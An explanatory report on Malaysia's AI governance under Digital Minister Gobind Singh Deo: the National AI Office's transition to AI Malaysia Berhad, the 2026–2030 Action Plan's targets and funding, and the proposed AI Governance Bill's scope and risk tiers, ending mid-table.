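# Malaysia's National AI Office under Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo

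## What was the National AI Office, and why did it become AI Malaysia?

The National AI Office (NAIO), part of the Ministry of Digital, coordinated Malaysia's policy on artificial intelligence from December 2024 to July 2026. Its work included a national plan for AI up to 2030 and the groundwork for the AI Governance Bill, which would be the country's first AI law covering all sectors. On 28 July 2026, the day the plan came out, a permanent government company called AI Malaysia Berhad took over from the office. The Bill was still in preparation in late November.

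Gobind Singh Deo, a lawyer who was communications minister from 2018 to 2020, has been Minister of Digital throughout. He answers to Parliament for AI policy, and the office, the company and the Bill all fall under his ministry.

The National AI Office began inside another agency. The government replaced it with AI Malaysia because it wanted a lasting body that could attract specialists and complete a five-year plan. AI Malaysia is more firmly established than the office was, but it has no more legal power over businesses that build or use AI, and it will not gain any until Parliament passes a law.

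### A new ministry takes over AI

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim created the Ministry of Digital in a December 2023 cabinet reshuffle by splitting the Ministry of Communications and Digital in two. The National AI Office launched on 12 December 2024, the new ministry's first anniversary, as the news site Twentytwo13 noted in *PM launches National AI Office*.

The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation, which had drawn up the national AI roadmap for 2021–2025, was still making AI policy nine months after the reshuffle. In September 2024 it issued the voluntary National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (the 2024 ethics guidelines). For technical standards, the International Science Council (2025), in a case study of Malaysia, described a separate AI committee at the Department of Standards with members from various sectors.

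The Cabinet approved the office as the new centre for this work on 28 August 2024, before those guidelines appeared. Shortly before the launch, Gobind said the office would help the government form its AI policies and draft the relevant laws, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia plans to launch national AI office*.

### Nineteen months inside MyDIGITAL Corporation

Anwar opened the office at a trade centre in Kuala Lumpur, and Shamsul Izhan Abdul Majid headed it. Twentytwo13 listed five priorities for the office: investment, innovation, collaboration, policy, and governance and security. According to the National AI Office's launch release (2024), MyDIGITAL Corporation would guide it "within the first year".

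MyDIGITAL Corporation is an agency of the same ministry, and a slightly odd place to put an AI office. According to the profile at the end of its *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), it monitors how ministries and agencies carry out the government's digital economy blueprint and "fourth industrial revolution" (4IR) policy, and serves as secretariat to a council on those subjects under the prime minister. The new office therefore had a host with access to the top of government and some experience in pressing other ministries for results. The arrangement did not give the office a regulator's powers or make it a separate organisation.

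On 8 June 2026, eighteen months after the launch, the national news agency Bernama still described the office as under incubation at MyDIGITAL in *NAIO Set To Be Officially Institutionalised On July 28* (2026). In the same report, Gobind said the coming change in the office's status would give it authority to oversee and coordinate AI affairs. But *About NAIO*, an early page on the office's website, had already called it "the central authority for advancing the nation's AI agenda". If the office needed the 2026 change to gain authority over AI affairs, it had until then worked mostly by persuasion.

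### The seven deliverables

The same web page listed seven "deliverables" for the office to pursue in its first year. The public record only partly covers what became of them. The best single source is a company statement of 12 September 2026, which names some of the work that AI Malaysia inherited. Astro Awani's *Tadbir urus AI perlu pacu, bukan halang inovasi* (2026) carried the statement in Malay. AI Malaysia also has a separate page for the ethics code, *Voluntary Artificial Intelligence (AI) Code Of Ethics (AICE)*.

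| Deliverable as first published | Purpose given at the time | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Technology Action Plan 2026–2030 | A roadmap to raise competitiveness and foreign investors' confidence | Delivered on 28 July 2026 as the National AI Action Plan 2026–2030 |
| AI Adoption Regulatory Framework | Rules to promote ethical and sustainable adoption | In effect replaced by the AI Governance Bill, still in preparation in November 2026 |
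| Acceleration of AI Technology Adaptation | Wider use of AI in the main sectors | An activity with no single end product; AI Malaysia continues it through the Action Plan |
| AI Code of Ethics | Responsible use of AI at every stage of management | Delivered as a code that AI Malaysia calls voluntary and non-binding |
| AI Impact Study for Government | An assessment of AI's effects within government | Astro Awani lists a public-sector impact study among the office's work |
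| National AI Trend Report | A market overview of how mature AI is in selected sectors | No published copy traced, and no mention in the September 2026 statement |
| Datasets related to AI technology | Data for initiatives aimed at particular groups | Astro Awani lists a handbook on dataset readiness; no datasets traced |

The Action Plan, the most important item, was late. It appeared more than nineteen months after the office opened and almost seven months into the period it covers. The last row shows a different kind of shortfall. A handbook on preparing datasets may well be useful, but it doesn't provide the data that was originally promised.

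The office also produced things that were not on the list. One is a guide for company directors, AI Malaysia's *Boardroom Primer to AI Adoption & Governance*, which is also voluntary. The office also worked with CyberSecurity Malaysia, the national cybersecurity agency, to build a platform called MY-AI Standards, which Gobind's ministry launched in March 2026. According to Twentytwo13's *How Malaysia is building the ‘trust infrastructure’ for AI*, the platform gives businesses access to more than 80 international standards in one place. It may be the most usable thing the office made for a small manufacturer trying to work out what "responsible AI" requires in practice.

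### Working groups and the first 100 days

Much of the office's expertise came from outside. In February 2025 it set up seven working groups of people from technology firms, universities, industry, government agencies and civil society, and it gave each group a task in National AI Office's *NAIO Engages Stakeholders to Shape Malaysia's AI Landscape* (2025):

- AI Sovereignty: Malaysia's control over its AI capabilities, data and infrastructure.
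- AI Regulation & Policy: a regulatory framework and the national strategic direction.
- AI Security: the threats that AI poses to national and digital security.
- AI Governance & Ethics: turning governance models and ethical guidelines into working practice.
- AI Safety: whether AI systems are trustworthy, reliable and in line with the public interest.
- AI Talent: a supply of skilled people.
- AI Advisory: advice on new trends and on the problems of putting AI to use.

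More than 170 experts attended the first meeting on 28 February 2025, including foreigners and Malaysians living abroad. Their recommendations were to inform the Action Plan, the regulatory framework and the governance models, according to the National AI Office's *Mesyuarat Pertama Kumpulan Kerja NAIO, Mendorong Kepimpinan AI Malaysia* (2025). Both releases promise objectives, deliverables and milestones for every group, but neither lists any, so it is hard to judge how much of the later plan came from the groups. The groups outlasted the office, at least on paper, since AI Malaysia's home page now presents all seven as its own.

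Three weeks after that meeting, the office marked its first 100 days with a progress report, whose wording varies between sources. Harapan Daily's *NAIO* (2025) ran a version stating that "AI is already making a difference in the daily lives of Malaysians". The Star's *NAIO marks first 100 days in driving Malaysia's AI transformation* (2025) carried a similar line from the ministry's statement. The version on the office's own website is more cautious, stating that the office "potentially brings real-world benefits" to communities (National AI Office, 2025).

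The careful wording is better because several of the results in the report don't come from those 100 days. The most concrete figure, that government officers save an average of 3.25 hours a week with AI tools, comes from a 2024 report by the National Digital Department, a separate government body. The office existed for only the last 20 days of 2024. The report also credits the office with strengthening the supply of talent through a university consortium and a programme called AI Nexus, but the office's own list of milestones dates both to May 2024.

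The office also said that a partnership with Google Cloud had extended AI tools to more than 400,000 civil servants in 23 ministries, 201 agencies and three state governments. That figure counts people with access and doesn't show how many of them used the tools, or for what. The figure of 800,000 people trained with Microsoft was a forecast of what Malaysia was "on track" to reach by the end of the year.

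The remaining claims are more modest and easier to believe. Within 100 days the office had recruited its working groups and held their first meeting, started talks and partnerships with industry, and contributed to a workshop on AI literacy at the Ministry of Education. It had also begun work on its deliverables. The report describes this as "significant headway", which looks generous given that the plan took another sixteen months.

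### From office to company

Gobind explained the change in June 2026, while opening a data centre. According to The Star's *Gobind* (2026), he said the office was "now ready to be institutionalised" and the aim was to bring together experts who could look at coming challenges and build guardrails in time. He also wanted to avoid a structure that was "too rigid". That makes more sense as a reason for choosing a company than as a reason for making a temporary office permanent, since a government can set up and reshape a company without going to Parliament each time.

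According to AI Malaysia's *FAQ*, the office was set up to lay foundations, and the company replaced it to carry out the plan over several years, with a broader mandate, "greater operational agility" and a better chance of attracting specialised staff. MyDIGITAL, the office's former host, used the phrase "core execution entity" for the company in *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026).

AI Malaysia has six functions:

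1. strategy, policy and foresight;
2. carrying out and coordinating the Action Plan across ministries and industries;
3. AI governance, trust and assurance;
4. international affairs and partnerships;
5. national capability, which covers talent and AI literacy;
6. the Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe).

Most of this continues the office's work, but the safety institute and the emphasis on delivery are new. Attracting investment was the first of the office's five aims, but it is not a separate item among the six.

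"Berhad" means "limited" and marks AI Malaysia as a company. GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* describes it as a permanent corporation under the Ministry of Digital. Under Malaysian law, a company is a legal person separate from its owners, so it can employ people, sign contracts, own property, hold money, and sue or be sued in its own name. An office in incubation is not a legal person and has to do these things through its host or its ministry. AI Malaysia must compete with technology firms for staff, so the largest gain is probably that it can set its own terms of employment, although the FAQ does not cover pay, contracts or funds.

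AI Malaysia is less permanent than a statutory body, because the government can wind up a company it owns without going back to Parliament. It will last as long as ministers want it and fund it.

AI Malaysia's board, chaired by Aireen Omar, first met on 11 September 2026, more than six weeks after the company's launch. The directors approved a board charter and interim limits of authority, which set out who may take which decisions. Aireen said that the board was not a passive observer and that the company would move fast, Astro Awani reported. Arzumy Md Yusof became chief executive on 23 November. He had run Fave Asia Technologies and been chief technology officer of its parent, Fave Group, which belongs to the payments company Pine Labs. He was also in the founding teams of the Malaysian start-ups Billplz and SAYS. Under him, the company will focus on AI governance, AI safety and the AI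 economy, according to Astro Awani's *AI Malaysia lantik Arzumy Md Yusof sebagai Ketua Pegawai Eksekutif*.

Incorporation gives AI Malaysia no public powers. It can publish a code, offer to test a system or call a meeting, but it would need an Act of Parliament to fine anyone or to force a business to report an accident, hand over test results or withdraw a product. Gobind acknowledged in June that a body to advise on regulation "may need some legislations to support that". The safety controls, testing and human oversight he has promised for high-risk AI depend on the Bill, as The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported in October. The proposed Central AI Authority, which would investigate incidents, also depends on it.

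The same limit applies inside government. According to the FAQ, AI Malaysia is meant to coordinate ministries and resolve "cross-cutting issues", but as a company under one ministry, it has no obvious way to overrule another. If it disagrees with the health ministry about a diagnostic tool, for example, the outcome will presumably depend on Gobind's standing in Cabinet and how interested the prime minister is.

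### MY-AISafe

Several countries have set up state institutes to test AI systems for dangerous flaws. *AI Governance* (2024), a white paper from the Kuala Lumpur think tank ISIS Malaysia, recommended a national AI safety institute the same month the office opened. The government announced one, called MY-AISafe, nineteen months later as a unit of AI Malaysia.

At the launch, the government described the institute as a source of technical expertise that would work with industry and universities to help regulators and organisations evaluate and reduce the risks of the AI they adopt. Gobind told Parliament on 24 November 2026 that it would research, test and assess safety risks, and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for all sectors that need them, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

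It is unclear how much of the institute exists. In September, setting it up was still one of AI Malaysia's current priorities, and in November Gobind told Parliament that the government was "developing" it. The launch coverage, the company's website and the November answer give no staff numbers, budget or test results. It is safest to treat MY-AISafe as still a plan, though it has a name and a parent organisation. Even when it has staff, it will depend on developers to let it examine their systems, unless the Bill obliges them to.

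Its regional counterpart is the ASEAN AI Safety Network. In Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to create the network, and Malaysia is to host its secretariat. Gobind expected the network's office to start work in early 2026, according to The Sun's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*.

### Who else makes AI policy

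AI Malaysia calls itself the national lead agency, and quite a few other agencies also work on AI. The office was already running when Gobind launched guidelines for the use of AI in the public sector in February 2025, but the guidelines came from the National Digital Department and the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC), the ministry's agency for promoting the digital economy, according to The Star's *Public sector AI adaptation guidelines launched* (2025). CyberSecurity Malaysia shares the work on standards. A Data Commission may join them to oversee data governance. In June 2026, the ministry hoped to introduce it in the fourth quarter and was still looking at what legislation it would need.

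People have also moved between these bodies. Adrian Marcellus was chief executive of MyDIGITAL Corporation, then the office's host, in October 2025, according to Gonzalez in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*. On 27 November 2026, four days after Arzumy started at AI Malaysia, MDEC announced Marcellus as its new chief executive. His brief is to speed up the growth of the digital economy and advance the aim of an "AI nation" by 2030, according to the summary of The Star's *MDEC appoints Adrian Marcellus as CEO* (2026). AI Malaysia exists to advance the same "AI nation" aim, so two agencies of one ministry now have new chiefs with a shared goal, and a business looking for help with AI could reasonably approach either one.

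The government itself recognises the risk of duplication. The first recommendation in the ISIS Malaysia paper was for a policymaking body with a clear agenda. Gobind made a similar case for AI Malaysia at the launch, saying that all sectors needed a place to come together and discuss their different risks. He told Parliament in November that the Bill's mechanisms would connect to existing channels of expertise "to avoid overlapping functions". His example was harm from AI companions and chatbots, including emotional dependence among children. The Health Ministry would cover mental health in such cases, and the Women, Family and Community Development Ministry would cover social protection.

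That is a sensible answer for incidents, where the question is which body should respond. It does less to resolve the overlap within Gobind's own ministry, where AI Malaysia, MDEC and the National Digital Department all have a role in AI adoption.

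## What does the Action Plan for 2026–2030 promise, and what money stands behind it?

The government hopes the Action Plan's 28 initiatives will make Malaysia an "AI nation" by 2030. The plan promises faster economic growth, 300,000 to 500,000 new AI-related jobs and a place among the ten countries best prepared for AI. AI Malaysia coordinates the work and publishes the full text in English and Malay.

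The plan's funding is less clear than its promises. The National AI Office, which wrote the plan, received RM18 million for 2026. The largest public sum clearly meant for AI is RM2 billion (about US$490 million), for a national AI cloud that a different agency leads.

### From draft to launch

In July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Digital (2025) invited the public to answer a questionnaire on what the plan should contain. Later that month Gobind said the plan would aim to make Malaysia a leading regional AI hub and set clear targets for climbing the global AI rankings, according to The Star's *Malaysia sets sights on regional AI leadership with 2026-2030 action plan* (2025). As of 6 October he expected to table it in December, as Nur Athirah Mohd Shaharuddin reported in *National Artificial Intelligence Action Plan 2026-2030 To Be Tabled In December* (2025).

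The National AI Office took comments on a draft, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan 2030*, until 30 November. This left at most a month to read them and finish the text by the promised date. The plan came out on 28 July 2026, about seven months late.

Because the plan was delayed, its draft was still unfinished when Anwar presented the 2026 national budget. Budget 2027 was the first that ministers could write using the final plan.

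The draft is a short set of slides. It defines an "AI nation" as a country that makes AI the main thrust of its development, its administration and people's daily lives. That definition comes from the Thirteenth Malaysia Plan, the government's general development plan for the same five years. As a reason to hurry, the draft says that other Southeast Asian countries were spending more on AI, training and computing power, and that without a new roadmap Malaysia risked losing skilled people and its share of foreign investment in AI.

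The basic structure hardly changed between the draft and the final plan. The clearest difference is that the final plan has numerical targets for growth, jobs and Malaysia's international rank, while the draft described the expected benefits in words, such as "new job opportunities and improved job satisfaction from AI".

### The 28 initiatives

Half of the initiatives are "Impact Engines", programmes for particular sectors. AI Malaysia's *National AI Action Plan 2026*, the official fact sheet, lists healthcare, cities, public services, manufacturing and financial services among these sectors. The other 14 are "Foundation Enablers", which provide what every sector needs, such as skilled people, research, data, computing power and rules.

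According to the draft, the office chose some sectors because they already contribute a lot to GDP and are organised well enough to spread AI quickly. It chose others because they are newer industries that the government favours in its industrial master plan. It chose a third group, which includes food security, education and the environment, for its social rather than economic value.

GovInsider describes the plan as having five pillars. They match the five headings under which the draft grouped the Foundation Enablers, so they seem to describe the shared groundwork and not a further layer above the 28 initiatives:

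- **Strengthening talent development** covers basic AI skills for everyone and specialists for industry. The draft wanted every Malaysian to learn "vibe coding", which means making software by describing it to an AI.
- **Developing policy** is a misleading name. It covers links between researchers and the businesses that might use their work.
- **Enhancing digital and data infrastructure** covers computing power and usable data.
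- **Increasing digital trust** covers safeguards, including the AI Governance Bill.
- **Expanding strategic investments** covers ways to combine public and private money.

### Six projects for the first 18 months

The draft proposed six "catalytic initiatives" that would have "tangible impact within 18 months". These appear to be the six early projects in its roadmap, each of which has a larger follow-up.

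| Project | First result in the draft | Follow-up in the draft | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnostics | A basic medical dataset for care and research | A national clinical dataset that includes radiology and pathology | Healthcare is an Impact Engine |
| City systems | A roadmap for a shared set of AI tools ("AI stack") in selected cities | A working system, ready to extend to other cities | Cities are an Impact Engine |
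| Citizen services | An AI interface for some services on MyGov, the government's online service platform | Personalised services that use MyDigital ID, the national digital identity | Public services are an Impact Engine |
| Talent | A global hunt for AI specialists | A network of specialists who can work from anywhere | Talent is among the Foundation Enablers |
| AI Growth Zones | A choice of locations | Launch of a zone | Not in the fact sheet |
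| Governance | A published framework for comment, including an AI Act | An AI Governance Act | Consultation on the Bill opened in July 2026; no Act yet |

The fact sheet on the final plan does not use the term "catalytic initiatives" or give these projects a separate deadline. If the 18 months run from the launch, they end in January 2028, instead of mid-2027 as on the original timetable. Only the governance project has an obvious public result so far.

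For the medical project, for example, the draft names no owner and gives no number of hospitals, scans or patients. A hospital that wants to use AI to read scans needs to know whether the system works on Malaysian patients, and a good national dataset would help test that. Someone has to collect and label the scans, protect patients' privacy and decide who may use them. The draft's roadmap leaves the appointment of "initiative owners" for later, and its measure of success is that the project has "addressed" uses of AI in diagnostics.

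The citizen services project is easier to check because people would be able to use it. Under the draft, "select services" would get an interface that accepts more than one kind of input, such as speech and typing. A single working service would arguably meet that description.

Several of the other first results are even easier to achieve. The government could define a city roadmap, identify growth zones and publish a governance framework without putting any AI to use. Such results are reasonable for the first stage of a plan, but they are a weak test of "tangible impact".

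The draft recommended a secretariat with real authority and a dashboard of performance indicators. AI Malaysia now serves as that secretariat. A public version of the dashboard would be the simplest way for outsiders to see which initiatives are late.

### Growth of 0.8 to 1.2 points

The fact sheet promises 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points of additional GDP growth a year, "roughly RM13 to 20 billion annually". The two ranges are consistent, since dividing the ringgit amounts by the percentages gives a GDP of RM1,625 billion at the low end and RM1,667 billion at the high end. Both are close to Malaysia's 2024 GDP at constant 2015 prices, so the ringgit figures probably leave out inflation.

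The wording, however, could describe two different promises. In 2025, a minister tied the 0.8% to 2028 and the 1.2% to 2030, which suggests a gradual gain that leaves the economy 1.2% larger in 2030 than it would have been without the plan. The fact sheet applies the whole range to every year, which suggests that each year's extra growth would add to the last.

The difference is large. Take the four full years left after the launch, 2027 to 2030:

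- If AI adds RM13–20 billion of new output every year, the economy is RM52–80 billion larger in 2030.
- If the gain only reaches 1.2% of GDP by 2030, the economy is RM20 billion larger.

The fact sheet's wording supports the first reading, which is also the much harder target. The jobs target supports it too, but only weakly, because a large part of any gain from AI should come from people who already have jobs. RM20 billion divided by 500,000 new jobs is RM40,000 of output per job, or about RM3,300 a month. That is very little for skilled AI work, since it has to cover profits as well as pay. RM80 billion would give RM160,000 per job.

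The higher reading is ambitious. Malaysia's Ministry of Finance projected growth of 4.0–4.5% for 2026, so an extra 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points would raise the growth rate by about 18% to 30%. That is a lot to expect from one technology in a middle-income economy within five years. It isn't impossible, but the fact sheet has no calculation showing where the gains would come from.

It will also be hard to tell whether the plan met the target. If the economy grows 5.5% in 2029, AI may have added a percentage point, or other countries may have bought more Malaysian chips. To separate the two, the government would need a published forecast of growth without the plan.

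The jobs target has a similar gap, because the fact sheet does not define an "AI-related" job. The term could cover an accountant who starts using an AI assistant, or only the engineer who built it. The fact sheet also does not subtract jobs lost to AI, although the draft had listed job disruption as one of the technology's effects.

Independent opinion on these figures is scarce. In October 2025 Muhammad Akmal Remli, who directs an AI institute at Universiti Malaysia Kelantan, told Bernama (2025) that Malaysia could become an AI nation by 2030 "if implementation is effective". He was commenting on the general aim and the new budget nine months before the plan came out, so his view is little help in judging whether 0.8 points or 300,000 jobs is realistic.

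### A top-ten rank

Malaysia also wants to be in the top 20 for "global AI readiness" by 2028 and the top 10 by 2030. The fact sheet does not name the ranking, but the wording suggests the Government AI Readiness Index of Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. In July 2025, Gobind said Malaysia ranked 24th of 193 countries in the 2024 edition of that index and 26th of 36 in Stanford University's AI Index for 2023.

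Malaysia would have to climb from 24th place to 20th by 2028, then rise ten more places in the next two years. Other countries are also trying to improve, so Malaysia's rank could fall even if its own services get better.

The OECD, which keeps a catalogue of national AI policies, describes the plan as moving Malaysia "from building readiness to delivering results", so a readiness rank is an odd choice for one of the plan's three headline targets. A government can improve its readiness by writing strategies and laws, long before factories or clinics gain anything from AI.

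### Two other plans for the same five years

The Action Plan is separate from the broader Malaysia Digital 2030 (MD2030), which Anwar had launched a month earlier, on 29 June 2026. MD2030 covers the whole digital economy, from online government services to digital skills, and builds on the older digital economy blueprint and 4IR policy, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Digital 2030 Launched* (2026).

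Xinhua's *Malaysia launches digital action plan to drive AI growth* (2026) gives its main targets for 2030:

- The digital economy should produce 30% of GDP.
- The country should gain 500,000 high-value jobs.
- The public sector should save RM4.5 billion through digital services.
- The government should offer 95% of its services fully online.

MD2030's target of 500,000 jobs matches the top of the Action Plan's range, but MD2030 counts high-value jobs and the Action Plan counts AI-related ones. A machine-learning engineer hired in 2028 could count towards both, so it would be wrong to add the targets together to get a million jobs.

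MD2030 has seven pillars of its own, and several ministries jointly lead each one. W.media's *Malaysia unveils Digital Action Plan 2030 (MD2030) in AI push* reported that the National AI Office would be one of the supporting agencies. MyDIGITAL's *Towards an AI Nation* shows that MD2030 tracks both the Oxford and Stanford rankings, which makes it more important for the government to say which one the Action Plan uses.

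The Digital Ministry launched its third five-year plan, the Digital Ministry Strategic Plan 2026–2030, on 27 November 2026. The plan has five strategic targets of its own and the same goal of making Malaysia an AI nation by 2030, according to The Star's *Digital Ministry launches five-year plan to drive AI nation goal* (2026).

### The money in Budget 2026

Budget 2025 came before both the office and the plan, and its money was for the year before the plan begins. In MyDIGITAL's *Budget 2025 Accelerates Malaysia’s Transformation in AI* (2024), Adrian Marcellus, who then worked there, welcomed the budget's AI incentives and research initiatives.

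Budget 2026 covers the plan's first year. In his speech on 10 October 2025, Anwar spoke of nearly RM5.9 billion across ministries and nearly RM20 million for the office, according to The Star's *Anwar* (2025). The Star's headline linked the larger sum to AI development, and Bernama described it the next day as money "to strengthen the AI sector". But the finance ministry's list of budget measures shows RM5.8 billion for research, development, commercialisation and innovation of every kind, with no separate figure for AI.

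The same list makes it possible to sort the rest:

| Measure in Budget 2026 | Sum | What kind of money it is |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Office | RM18 million | Public money for the office's work on talent, infrastructure and governance |
| Sovereign AI cloud | RM2 billion | Public investment, led by the communications regulator |
| Research and development in all ministries | RM5.8 billion | General research money, often presented as AI money |
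| Digital acceleration grants from MDEC | RM53 million | Public grants that AI shares with blockchain and quantum computing |
| Finance for skills training | RM650 million | Covers many fields, with AI, electric vehicles and semiconductors as priorities |
| Extra 50% tax deduction for smaller firms | No sum given | Tax relief on approved AI and cybersecurity training |
| Microsoft cloud region and Google data centre | US$2.2 billion and US$2 billion | Private investment |

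The office received RM18 million, or about RM3 for every RM1,000 in the general research budget. This was slightly less than the RM20 million allocated to GovTech Malaysia, a new unit for government digital applications. The money can pay for a small expert staff, some studies and a few pilot projects, but not for 28 national initiatives, so the plan depends on money that other ministries, agencies and companies control.

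The sovereign AI cloud is the best example. An AI cloud is a pool of powerful computers that people use over the internet, and "sovereign" means that the country controls the system and its data. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which falls under the communications minister rather than Gobind, leads the project. The finance ministry counts investments by statutory bodies such as MCMC separately from ordinary government spending, so part of the RM2 billion may come from the commission's own funds.

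In November 2026 the United States pledged US$50 million towards the cloud and opened a way for American technology companies to take part, according to the Thai business daily bangkokbiznews (2026). The pledge is worth roughly RM200 million, a tenth of what Malaysia is investing. The money helps, but it makes "sovereign" harder to define. If American firms supply the chips or run the software, Malaysia's control of the cloud will depend on its contracts with them.

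The cloud funding is a large, identifiable source of money for the plan's work on data and computing power. Work on better public services can draw on the GovTech unit, and the talent initiatives can draw on the tax relief and training finance. The AI section of the finance ministry's list includes nothing for a medical dataset or city systems, two of the projects listed in the draft to start first "with funding secured". The health ministry or city governments may pay for them from their general budgets, but neither the draft nor the fact sheet assigns them the cost.

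### Budget 2027

On 15 August 2026, Gobind said that the new company, AI Malaysia, needed significant funding for experts and infrastructure and that he would focus on this in the coming budget, according to Bernama's *Digital Ministry Studying Incentives To Promote AI Use In 2027 Budget* (2026). He also wanted help for small traders, since the cost of AI tools can stop people from using them even when they understand the benefits. He said it was too early to give details.

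The prospects for funding the plan looked good. The Ministry of Finance's *Pre Budget Statement 2027* (2026) listed digitalisation and AI among the government's priorities, alongside protecting households from an energy crisis and rising living costs. Anwar then presented a record budget of RM510 billion on 9 October, up from RM470 billion, according to The Star's *Budget 2027* (2026).

It is not clear how much AI Malaysia received. The summary of The Star's *Digital Ministry pushes AI nation goal under Budget 2027* (2026) lists the ministry's broad aims (a stronger digital ecosystem, local technology talent and a workforce ready for the future) but gives no sum for the company. Parliament's lower house passed the budget on 27 November.

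General research funding rose to RM6 billion, according to a separate report in The Star's *Budget 2027* (2026) coverage. That is about 3% more than in Budget 2026, but the total budget grew by 8.5%, so research's share fell slightly. This is the first budget since the launch of the Action Plan, which aims to turn Malaysia from a buyer of AI into a producer.

### Free AI tools for 100,000 young people

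At the plan's launch, Anwar offered young Malaysians three months of free access to premium AI tools. This is the promise most people are likely to notice, though it is not a budget measure. To qualify, they must be aged 18 to 30 and complete set courses in subjects such as AI safety, generative AI and cloud computing. The offer was to start on 31 August and reach about 100,000 people in its first phase, according to *马来西亚拟推出“全民人工智能计划”* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by the Chinese business site 每经网.

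The courses belong to AI Untuk Rakyat ("AI for the People"), a programme the government launched in January 2024, but the reward for finishing them is new.

Neither report of the offer includes its cost or who pays. At US$20 a month, three months for 100,000 people would cost US$6 million, or about RM24 million, more than the office's whole allocation for 2026. The government may well pay much less, because AI companies have good reason to give discounts to future customers.

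One sensible part of the design is that people learn something about the tools and their risks before they get them. But the free period lasts only three months, after which a student or a small trader faces the same subscription price that Gobind described as an obstacle in August.

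## What would the AI Governance Bill require?

The AI Governance Bill would place legal duties on almost every organisation that builds or uses AI in Malaysia. These organisations would have to apply five general principles and report anything that goes wrong. For high-risk systems, they would also have to assess the dangers, keep records and make sure people supervise the AI. The Bill would ban systems built or used with intent to cause harm, and a new Central AI Authority would investigate incidents.

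These proposals come from the Consultation Paper, which the National AI Office published on 10 July 2026, before anyone had drafted the Bill's clauses. The public had three weeks to comment. The paper leaves several major questions open, including what the penalties would be and who would compensate an injured person.

### The voluntary rules

The voluntary 2024 ethics guidelines contain seven principles, which the International Science Council lists as fairness; reliability, safety and control; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability; and the pursuit of human benefit and happiness. In *Insight into Malaysia's Newly Launched AI Governance & Ethics Guidelines*, the law firm LHAG expected later laws to build on the guidelines and advised businesses to adapt early.

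The National AI Office promised a code of ethics in 2024, but the science ministry's AI roadmap had already planned one, with the work spread over 2021 to 2025, according to the Asia Society. A government press release, *MY-AI Standards to Anchor Trusted AI Development and Address Deepfake Risks* (2026), shows that the code was still in development in March 2026. AI Malaysia describes the finished code as helping organisations apply the seven principles when they design, build and use AI.

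The office's other promise, a "regulatory framework", became a proposal for legislation. Gobind asked the office for recommendations and planned to take them to Cabinet before work on a bill began, The Sun reported. In the Consultation Paper, the office gave two reasons for a general law. Separate rules for each sector were producing "differing standards and approaches", and existing tools mostly respond after something has gone wrong, according to *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It*, an analysis by the Indian non-profit CyberPeace.

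The code would remain in place alongside the law. In October, Gobind told the Dewan Rakyat, the elected lower house, that the code, along with MY-AISafe and the MY-AI Standards platform, would support the Bill with guidance and safety testing, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*.

### Who and what the Bill would cover

The Consultation Paper has an unusually wide scope. It would cover an AI system from early development until withdrawal if any one of these is true, as Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) set out:

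- someone puts the system on the market or into service in Malaysia;
- someone designs, develops or uses it in Malaysia;
- a Deployer established in Malaysia uses it, wherever the computers that run it are.

The bill would therefore cover a chatbot hosted on American servers once a Malaysian bank uses it. It would also cover a system that engineers in Penang build only for customers in Germany.

One of the bill's two exemptions is for systems used solely for national defence or security. A face-recognition system that the army shares with an airport operator would apparently still be covered by the law.

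The other exemption is for personal, family or household use. Children mostly use AI companions at home for personal reasons, so the Bill would not cover those apps if the exemption applied to the product as well as the person using it. The ministry clearly doesn't intend that, since it wants developers of children's chatbots to build in content filters and assess risks regularly, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026). The simplest solution would be to exempt families but keep companies' duties.

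The Bill would give duties to Developers and Deployers, which can be people or organisations. A Developer materially shapes what a system can do, how well it works, what limits it has or what risks it creates. Examples from the law firm Baker McKenzie include whoever trains a model, adapts it for a particular use, integrates it into a larger system or modifies it later. A Deployer decides whether, where and how people use the system. One organisation can be both, and each party's responsibility would depend on how much control it has.

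These roles resemble, but don't exactly match, those in Malaysia's data protection law, under which a controller decides why and how to use personal data and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. As CyberPeace points out, a company that offers a hosted model could be a Developer under the Bill but only a processor under the data law. Its contracts would have to cover both roles.

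### "Due regard" to five principles

Developers and Deployers of every covered system, including low-risk ones, would owe "due regard" to five principles:

1. **Human dignity.** People keep meaningful control, and a person can review important decisions.
2. **Transparency and explainability.** The more a system can affect people, the more its operators should be able to explain it.
3. **Accountability.** An identifiable person or organisation stays responsible and can't blame the machine.
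4. **Safety and security.** Precautions come before the harm, in proportion to how likely and severe it is.
5. **Data governance.** Data is lawful, secure, suitable for its purpose and properly sourced.

"Due regard" means actively applying the principles in a way that suits the system, its setting and its possible effects. It does not require a particular result, so a company might keep good records of how it considered each principle and still sell a poor product. Much will depend on the regulations, codes and standards that are to follow the Act.

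The 2024 ethics guidelines listed fairness and inclusiveness as separate principles, but neither has its own heading here. Fairness comes up under data governance, as something good data improves. This matters to a job applicant who suspects that a hiring tool prefers men, because the fault may lie in how the employer uses the tool rather than in its data.

### Four harms and three tiers

The risk rules give a non-exhaustive list of four kinds of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Federal Constitution, and "contravention of any written law". To judge a risk, the Authority would consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and whether it would be reversible.

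Baker McKenzie's summary gives the three tiers and what follows from each:

| Tier | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Unacceptable risk | Someone developed or deployed the system with intent to cause harm | Outright ban |
| 2: High risk | No intent to cause harm, but the system creates a risk of it | Risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
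| 3: Low risk | No foreseeable material harm | Due regard to the principles, good practice and lighter compliance |

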